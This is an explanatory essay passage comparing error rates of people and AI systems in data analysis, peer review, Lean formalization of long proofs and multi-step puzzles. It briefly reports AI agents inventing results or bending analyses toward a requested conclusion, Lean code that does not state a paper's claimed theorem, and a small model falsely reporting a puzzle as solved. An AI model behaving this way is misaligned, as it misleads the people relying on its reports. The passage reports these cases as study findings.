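The examples also came from topics where researchers expected disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is more representative because it used a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study. They reached the same conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, found no effect or an unclear result 24% of the time, and reached the opposite conclusion 2% of the time. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave almost the same numerical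 result as the original. Agreement can be higher on well-understood questions. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of another brain-imaging method, at least 80% of 38 analyses agreed on five of seven hypotheses about a group of participants.

These figures suggest that it is fairer to compare an AI system's disagreements with an experienced analyst to those between two experienced analysts. An AI system that disagrees with an experienced analyst on a quarter of such questions may be doing no worse than a second experienced analyst would.

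### Giving the same data to many AI analysts

Researchers have begun to run many-analysts studies with AI agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football data. Like the human teams, the agents made different choices and often reached opposite conclusions. Another AI system checked each analysis for basic failures, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity, and passed 67% of the analyses.

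The failure rate depended heavily on the model and the instructions. With neutral instructions, the checker rejected 5% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The checker was also a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. When Bertran and colleagues told agents to search hard for evidence for the hypothesis, the checker rejected most of the resulting analyses.

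Even among the analyses that passed, instructions affected the conclusions. Agents told to hunt for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. A manager who asks an agent to "find evidence that we should enter this market" may therefore get a technically respectable report that supports entry, while a neutral request to another agent could produce the opposite conclusion.

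In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of stock market data and six hypotheses to test. This followed an earlier study in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested similar hypotheses. The earlier study took about 27 years of labour. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 each.

Most of the disagreement between agents came from a few choices. Whether they measured trading volume in shares or in dollars explained 95% of the variation in their answers on whether it had grown. The spread hardly changed when the agents reviewed each other's work and revised their own. It shrank sharply when they saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams had, so agreement among them could make a result look more certain than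 it is.

Agents can also miss choices that matter. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from AI analyses did not fit their prepared list of categories, and one such choice changed a conclusion. These choices can be as small as how a program orders two records with the same date, which in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) determined which record counted as a person's first.

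This variation is helpful if used carefully. Gao and Xiao had agents list the reasonable ways to analyse the data behind ten published studies, discard the invalid ones and run the rest. The agents reproduced the original estimates in every case. In eight of the ten studies, though, fewer than half of the analyses they considered valid gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. An AI system decided which analyses were valid, and it may have misjudged some of them. Almost any firm can afford to have 20 agents redo an important calculation and investigate why their results differ, whereas few could pay for 29 teams of analysts.

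### Mistakes that nobody noticed

Some mistakes are clear-cut, such as a spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row of a column. Raymond Panko, who has collected audits of working spreadsheets since the 1990s, reports that about nine in ten contained at least one error. This is roughly what the chain formula would predict if 1% of formulas are wrong, since a spreadsheet with 200 separate formulas would then have an 87% chance of containing an error.

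Many spreadsheet errors do little damage. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson found mistakes in 0.8% to 1.8% of the formulas in 50 spreadsheets that organisations were using. When they traced the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets, many changed no numbers, others affected only unimportant ones, and a few substantially changed key results. The task error rate must therefore be well below nine in ten.

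Checking work for errors helps, but less than one might expect. In an experiment by Panko, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone found 63% of the errors planted in it, and groups of three found 83%. If the three people had missed errors independently, they would together have found 95%, so the members of a group were probably missing many of the same ones.

In two studies, reviewers of medical papers missed most of the flaws. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment in which the medical journal *BMJ* inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to its reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 for the three papers, so reviewers caught about 30% of the errors.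 In the other study, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of medical trials.

Training reviewers has not clearly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials varied too much to rule out an effect. One obstacle is that reviewers usually see only the paper and, as Silberzahn and colleagues note, rarely work with the data, so they have little chance of finding a mistake in the calculations. Most papers have more than one reviewer. If four reviewers each caught 30% of errors independently, they would together catch 76%, but Panko's results for groups suggest that the true figure would be lower.

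AI systems can now do some of this checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The results are not directly comparable with those of the *BMJ* experiment, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system could score well even if it wasted editors' time by flagging many correct sentences.

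*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty equations, in 2,500 published machine learning papers that had passed peer review. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 83% of them. In papers from NeurIPS, a leading conference, the average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. If 83% of those flags are also correct, the 2025 papers contain about five real mistakes each on average, most of them minor.

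### Estimating an error rate from an audit

An audit can make work look better or worse than it is. It looks better when auditors miss errors. If an auditor who catches 60% of errors finds three in a report, the best guess is that the report contains five. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, as Panko and Schroter did, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

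Selection bias usually makes professional analysts' work look worse than it is. Researchers tend to study fields where they already suspect errors, and a company is more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet that has caused trouble. People also remember the alarming results, such as the disagreement among an insurance company's underwriters that inspired a book. Studies that compare experts with formulas favor the formulas, because they need many similar cases with clear outcomes, which is where formulas work best.

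A firm can avoid the selection problem by randomly sampling its own work. Suppose the bicycle firm picks 30 old reports on import rules at random, has someone redo them without seeing the originals, and finds that three were wrong. Its best estimate of the human task error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Narrowing that to within 2.5 percentage points either way would take about 550 reports, more than most firms have. In the earlier example, the choice between an agent and an employee changed when the employee's error rate rose from 10% to 15%, so a small audit often can't determine which to choose, though it can still reveal that a supposedly reliable team is wrong a third of the time.

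## Errors in long mathematical proofs, by people and by AI

The bicycle firm can check an old report only by having someone redo it, and the second version may be wrong too. Errors in long reasoning are easier to identify in mathematics. A proof is a chain of steps from agreed assumptions to a conclusion, and each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Mathematicians can therefore determine whether a 40-year-old argument was right without waiting to see how events turn out.

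Published proofs leave out steps that their authors consider obvious, and mistakes often occur in these missing steps. Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, regardless of whether a professor or an AI agent wrote the proof.

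*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same total.) A reviewer suggested formalizing the argument. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted large parts of it, but the last step needed a claim that the manuscript had not addressed, which the researcher could add only as an assumption. The formalized proof therefore shows only that the theorem is true if the assumption is.

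Formalizing a long proof used to take years. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier and collaborators spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about groups with an odd number of elements, and finished in 2012. That theorem is one part of a much longer proof, which AI agents have now formalized in less than a month.

### The classification of finite simple groups

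There are 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same afterwards. Any two of these rotations done in a row have the same effect as a single one of the 24, and each rotation can be undone by one of the 24. A collection of transformations with these properties is a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which cannot be broken down further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and the largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

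Mathematicians had to find these groups and then prove that there are no others. The proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) by Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Axiom announced in October 2026 that its staff had directed dozens of AI agents in rewriting the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

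The agents' work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. Some of the published claims were false. In *Proof errors*, a list of mistakes in published proofs, Bernstein notes that Axiom gave counterexamples to more than 30 such claims.

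The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps show that nothing is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the terms. An involution is an element that undoes itself when repeated, like a half turn of the cube. Its centralizer consists of the elements that commute with it, meaning that combining the two in either order gives the same result. A normal subgroup is the kind that mathematicians use to break a group down, and *O*(*G*) is the largest normal subgroup of *G* that has an odd number of elements. A group *G* is unbalanced if it has an involution *t* with centralizer *C* such that *O*(*C*) does not lie inside *O*(*G*). The theorem describes what unbalanced groups can look like.

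The 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem depends on an assertion for which Axiom found counterexamples. Because the assertion is false, adding more detail could not have saved the proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem without that assertion. The theorem and the classification are therefore both true, but the published proof of both contained a false step for 40 years.

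### How a flawed proof reached a true conclusion

Thirty-four noteworthy deviations in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. This is careful work by most standards, but a proof this long would need far more care to be free of errors. If mathematicians made one serious error per 1,000 pages, a 15,000-page proof would have about a one in three million chance of containing no serious errors, by the chain formula. The true rate of deviations may also be higher than Axiom's count, since an agent that works around a bad argument may not notice that it was bad.

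The conclusion was right anyway, probably because mathematicians rarely rely on a single chain of reasoning. They test a statement on examples, compare it with similar results and use it in other work, where a false statement tends to cause contradictions. By the time they write out a proof, they often have good reasons to believe the result. If that proof fails, another will usually work.

The same confidence makes errors harder to spot. Google DeepMind's AI recently found a faulty step in a published paper by the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger. Zeilberger (2026) confirmed the mistake, which was easy to fix and obvious in hindsight. The lemma (an intermediate result) was true, and he suggested that the referees had read the passage too quickly because they believed it. This resembles the belief bias that psychologists find with syllogisms.

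Mathematicians also correct each other over time. Several of them are writing a second, reorganised proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which Daniel Gorenstein helped begin before he died in 1992. The public list of errors in its volumes (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) names 18 people who found mistakes. Experts announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, although nobody had published a full treatment of one class, the quasithin groups. This was the largest known gap in the first proof, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004, in about 1,200 pages.

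So a large group of experts reached a correct conclusion through 15,000 pages that contained serious mistakes, some of which they did not find for decades. But flawed proofs do not always lead to correct conclusions. Bernstein's list includes a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 and many people used until Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample in 2002.

### How often published proofs contain errors

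The best-known estimate comes from 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport read them and judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. Lamport's definition of an error, which Bernstein quotes, is a false claim, in a result or its proof, that the author thought was true, so misprints don't count.

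If these papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 47%. But they were all papers that one mathematician had reviewed, and Bergman may have missed some errors. Finding errors in a third of papers is compatible with very careful work. If a typical paper has 200 steps, the chain formula implies that authors make a mistake on about one step in 500.

Bernstein's list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it records known errors without counting the papers that have none. But it shows how much damage an error can do. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found practical attacks on OCB2, an encryption method in an international standard. The attacks were possible because the 2004 proof of OCB2's security was wrong. Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem published in 1999 in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, and did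 not know whether the theorem was true.

AI now makes it easy to look for more errors. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using it to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. A co-author had already noticed it, and the theorem still seems to hold. In other cases, the AI found counterexamples to published theorems. Checking a flagged mistake usually took minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

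If "a few dozen" means 36, at least 14% of the papers contained a mistake. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many the AI missed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs, and concluded that a single request to a model would have caught more than half. An AI that caught half of the errors in Castillo-Ramirez's papers would have missed as many as it found, but errors that lead to retraction may be easier to spot than ordinary ones.

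### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a much larger check, appeared in December 2026. Gemini 4 translated papers in mathematics and computer science into Lean and tried to prove their results. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a count of 27,939 papers on 5 December. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 records are labelled "Refuted Key Results".

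That is about 4% of the papers. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, an item by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, gives the same share and reports minor remarks, such as differences in wording, on 75% of the papers.

In one flagged paper, on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. Gemini gave a counterexample, a curve that approaches zero without reaching it, and then proved corrected versions of the theorems with an extra condition. Other cases look worse, such as a 2025 article in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*. According to miho, the AI's report on it describes averages whose real part stays at one half, although by the article's result they should approach 1. The AI repaired that result but not several other problems it found in the article.

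A flagged paper may still be correct. Lean can confirm that a counterexample refutes the formal statement, but Gemini may have mistranslated the paper's statement, missed a condition or used an old version. Google DeepMind warns that the match between the papers and their translations is experimental and needs human verification. It had not contacted the authors before release.

Errors in translation could be common enough to explain many of the flags. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization, and Lean accepted all the code. Experts then compared 494 definitions and results with the originals and judged 21 (about 4%) unfaithful. If Gemini mistranslates main results about as often, and many of the mistranslations are false statements, a large part of the 1,109 flags may be false alarms. The two systems differ, so the 4% rate is only a reason to treat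 the flags with caution.

The 4% figure may also be too low, because the label covers only main results that appear to be false. It leaves out true results with faulty proofs, like Zeilberger's lemma. We would learn more by checking a random sample of 100 flagged papers and 100 unflagged ones with their authors than we do from the full count.

AI may have made some of the mistakes. About 90% of the papers date from 2021 or later, and AI has written a growing share of recent mathematics. *SnapJudge* (2026) sampled one proof from each of a large set of papers on the preprint site arXiv and classified 17.6% of the proofs from August 2026 as AI-generated. Its detector flagged fewer than one in 10,000 proofs from before ChatGPT.

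### AI's own record

AI has also produced a great deal of correct mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so they were not the main reason for the increase. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

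The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allows a closer comparison between people and AI. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and that two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, took a year to repair it. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalized a simplified version of the finished proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using 29,500 intermediate theorems. The two tasks differed, because Claude had a published proof to follow and Wiles had to invent much of the mathematics.

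Claude's agents did not manage this at first. They lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, so that each agent could work on proving one statement. The platform stored statements and proofs separately, so an agent could build on a statement before it was proved. Lean checked the finished proof and would have rejected any faulty step, so errors could not accumulate unnoticed.

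AI makes more visible mistakes when nobody formalizes its work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Those three are less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code.

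This does not mean that OpenAI's system makes fewer mistakes than the people whose papers Bergman reviewed, as the available figures count different things.

| Papers | Share with a problem | What counts as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 51 that Bergman reviewed | 33% | Any incorrect statement the author believed |
| A few dozen that Castillo-Ramirez checked | Perhaps 14% | A mistake that AI flagged and a mathematician confirmed |
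| About 28,000 in Google DeepMind's collection | 4% | A main result that AI reported as false |
| 722 from OpenAI | 0.4% | Withdrawal within about a month |

Experts had had only about a month to read 722 difficult papers when Buzzard reported the withdrawals. A false step in the classification lasted 40 years, so more errors may well be found in OpenAI's papers. On the other hand, most of the errors that Bergman found may not have been serious enough for anyone to withdraw the paper. A fair comparison would give human and AI papers of similar difficulty to the same reviewers without telling them which papers were by AI.

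### What a checked theorem leaves open

Once Lean has accepted a proof, the formal statement is proved, but it may differ from the statement in the paper. Buzzard shows how easily this can happen with Fermat's Last Theorem, which someone might write in Lean as the claim that no natural numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. That claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

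Lean would expose this mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the translation required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be trivially true because no such *n* exists, and Lean would accept a proof that doesn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

Buzzard reports that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might assume it had.

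Anyone who knows Lean can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. The statement of the classification is harder to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and he considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. For example, if the code had defined the Monster incorrectly, the real Monster would be missing from the theorem's list of groups, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. This argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because extra groups on the list would not make the theorem false.

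Even when the main statements match, the formal proof may not follow the published one. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reports a comparison, made with AI agents, between parts of Claude's proof and the papers behind it. One source defines a modular elliptic curve by its geometry, whereas the Lean code requires certain numbers attached to the curve to match the coefficients of another mathematical object. Asher found no formal theorem connecting the two definitions. None of the differences turned out to be an error, and Fermat's Last Theorem is still proved. But anyone relying on a lemma from the original papers can't assume that Lean has checked it.

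Some formal proofs also depend on results that nobody has formalized. In Formal Papers, Gemini treats certain well-known theorems, which the project calls megatheorems, as extra axioms, so the conclusion is proved only if those theorems are true. By contrast, Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel could also contain a bug, and its developers fixed one in 2026. Other people can guard against this by running the check again, although this is difficult for large proofs. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, cites an independent check that covered all 175,187 modules of the Riemann hypothesis proof and examined whether the formal statement was right.

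Researchers are trying to automate the comparison between papers and code. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), an ordinary program traces everything that a formal proof relies on, and a language model judges whether the formal statement means the same as the paper's. The tracing is as reliable as other software, but the language model can judge wrongly. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for formalizing the classification literature, illustrates why the comparison is difficult. Two papers may use the same name for different objects, and a third may treat those objects as identical. To translate the third paper correctly, someone has to work out what its author meant.

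### Whether people have to understand a proof

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians read a proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in other work, and come to trust the theorem if it holds up. Their trust does not come from checking every logical step. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that a formal proof of a computer program could ever earn the same trust, because it is too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. Their doubt might seem to apply to a 43-million-line proof.

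One reply is that nobody has to read all 43 million lines to know that each step is valid, because the kernel has checked them and others can rerun the check. Under the social process, a false step in the classification stood for 40 years, although many of the best group theorists worked on the classification and used it. Formal checking is now better evidence than the social process that a theorem is true.

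De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that what people want from a program is informal, so translating it into a formal specification has to be an informal step too. This part of their argument has held up well. It explains why 38 OpenAI theorems can come with valid Lean code that does not state them, and why only someone who understands the mathematics can detect the mismatch.

Their objection is also strong because mathematicians want more from a proof than to know that a theorem is true. A good proof shows why it is true and suggests how to prove other things. Even Anthropic, which argues that formal proofs may be the only way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics, does not think they should replace explanations that people can understand.

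Careful formalization can improve understanding. Zeilberger thinks that writing the flawed proof formally from the beginning would have exposed the mistake and guided the explanation, and later worked this way with collaborators. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect that a well-coordinated effort to formalize mathematics would help mathematicians explore and discover more, but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. A library of formal mathematics is useful only if others can find and reuse its definitions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* partly meets this need for a 7,500-page reference work on geometry by linking every formal result to the passage it came from.

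### Work without a proof checker

Lean lets people delegate proofs to an AI that is often wrong. If an agent produces a valid proof on only one attempt in ten, it can keep trying, and the failed attempts use only computing time. In the delegation rule, Lean's catch rate is close to 100%. In the earlier example, 14% of the agent's import reports still contained an error after the $200 check, but a check that caught 99.9% of its mistakes would cut that to 0.02%. A correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agents would be wrong on a task where nobody could test each step.

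Few professions have anything like Lean. AI reviewers like those in Litvak's test miss many errors, and a person still has to judge whether each objection is right, which can become a bottleneck. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has corrected errors in his books for more than fifty years, checking every report himself. He stopped looking at new reports from 25 November because readers with language models were sending them faster than he could read them (Knuth, 2026, *Moratorium*). Most of the recent reports were of errors that others had already reported.

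Some kinds of error also do less harm in mathematics than in other work. A true theorem stays true while people look for a better argument, so mathematicians could repair the 1986 proof 40 years later with little harm done. If the bicycle firm enters a market because of a faulty forecast, it can't recover the money by finding the mistake later. An analyst whose forecast contains a false step also has less reason to hope that the conclusion is right anyway, because nobody has tested that conclusion on hundreds of examples.

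Parts of ordinary work can still be checked mechanically. Programmers run automatic tests, although these cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The bicycle firm could have a program verify that the stock in its warehouse follows from deliveries and sales, and then let an AI write that part of the forecast. It could even formalize the whole profit calculation in Lean, which would confirm that the profit follows from the assumptions. Lean would not check whether those assumptions are true, and one of them might be that rivals will not change their prices.

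## Tests of people and AI on the same multi-step problems

The available error rates for proofs by people and by AI come from different papers and count different kinds of mistake. A shared test allows a direct comparison by giving people and AI the same questions and marking their answers the same way. The people's score, called the human baseline, depends on who took the test and under what conditions, as well as on how well people reason.

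### What makes a comparison fair

If the bicycle firm tests an AI agent against its own staff on import rules, the staff need the same information and tools as the agent, including a search engine if the agent has one. They also need as much time as they would have at work, and a reason to try.

The firm should also test people who know the subject. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman (2025) notes that most adults outside Canada probably can't name the leader of a single Canadian province, but nobody would call it superhuman to name all ten. Newman would call an AI superhuman at an exam only if nobody could do better, even after careful preparation.

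Few published baselines meet these conditions. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

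### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested AI models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. Many people read it as proof that AI models can't really reason. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

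In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, solved small versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the results as further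 evidence that reasoning models fail on problems unlike those in their training.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat with three seats, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed these cases from a revised version of their paper and pointed out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle whose solution takes 11 moves.

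Lawsen also argued that the models had failed on the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out. Some models stopped partway and gave the length of the list as the reason. But by Lawsen's own calculation, the length limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point of collapse. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, before the models had run out of room.

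When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although there were only a few trials. This shows that they could write down the method, perhaps from memory, but not that they could carry out the steps themselves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled at about eight disks. Answer length therefore can't be the whole explanation. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats, which took up to 200 moves, but had much more trouble with five pairs and three seats. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which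 also depends on whether the same few moves work repeatedly and how many choices lead to dead ends.

The original paper had no human baseline. Datatechvibe's *Apple Says AI Models Collapse When Facing Hard Puzzles* quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who noted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. People's results would depend heavily on the conditions. Few could recite 255 moves with nothing in front of them, but someone who could see and move real disks would probably finish in an afternoon after learning the method. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether models whose accuracy collapses at eight disks do better or worse than people would.

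Later results do not support the idea of a fundamental barrier. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro writes steadily more reasoning as the plan becomes more complex. Claude's agents have since formalized the much longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although they had a proof checker and a place to store their work, which the models in the Apple experiment lacked. The original results do show that a model may know a method and still be unable to follow it for hundreds of steps without help.

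### Following a long procedure

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models' accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on.

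To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the models could see. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record also reduced accuracy somewhat. Larger models were just as prone to repeat their own mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

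Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, failed at four steps, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. By the chain formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693, though a short test would barely show the difference between them.

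Following unfamiliar rules is harder than adding numbers. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked what position would follow from a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every detail right about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. Accuracy fell when the models had to work through several moves. If a model got each move right 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten moves in a row right about 66% of the time.

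A model may also fail to detect its own errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a very small model, at the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and continued with dozens of invalid moves. Its last line, at move 63, incorrectly reported that every disk had reached the target peg. The shortest solution takes 127 moves.

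### A million steps without an error

Dividing the work makes much longer procedures possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER makes a new call to a language model for every move and includes only the information needed for that move, so earlier reasoning can't interfere. The system samples answers for each move until one leads every other by *k* votes. It discards answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, because badly formatted answers often contain other mistakes.

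Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. If *p* is more than one half and the answers are independent, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If 99% of answers are right, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one move in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each extra vote in the lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance of success to about 99%. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were enough.

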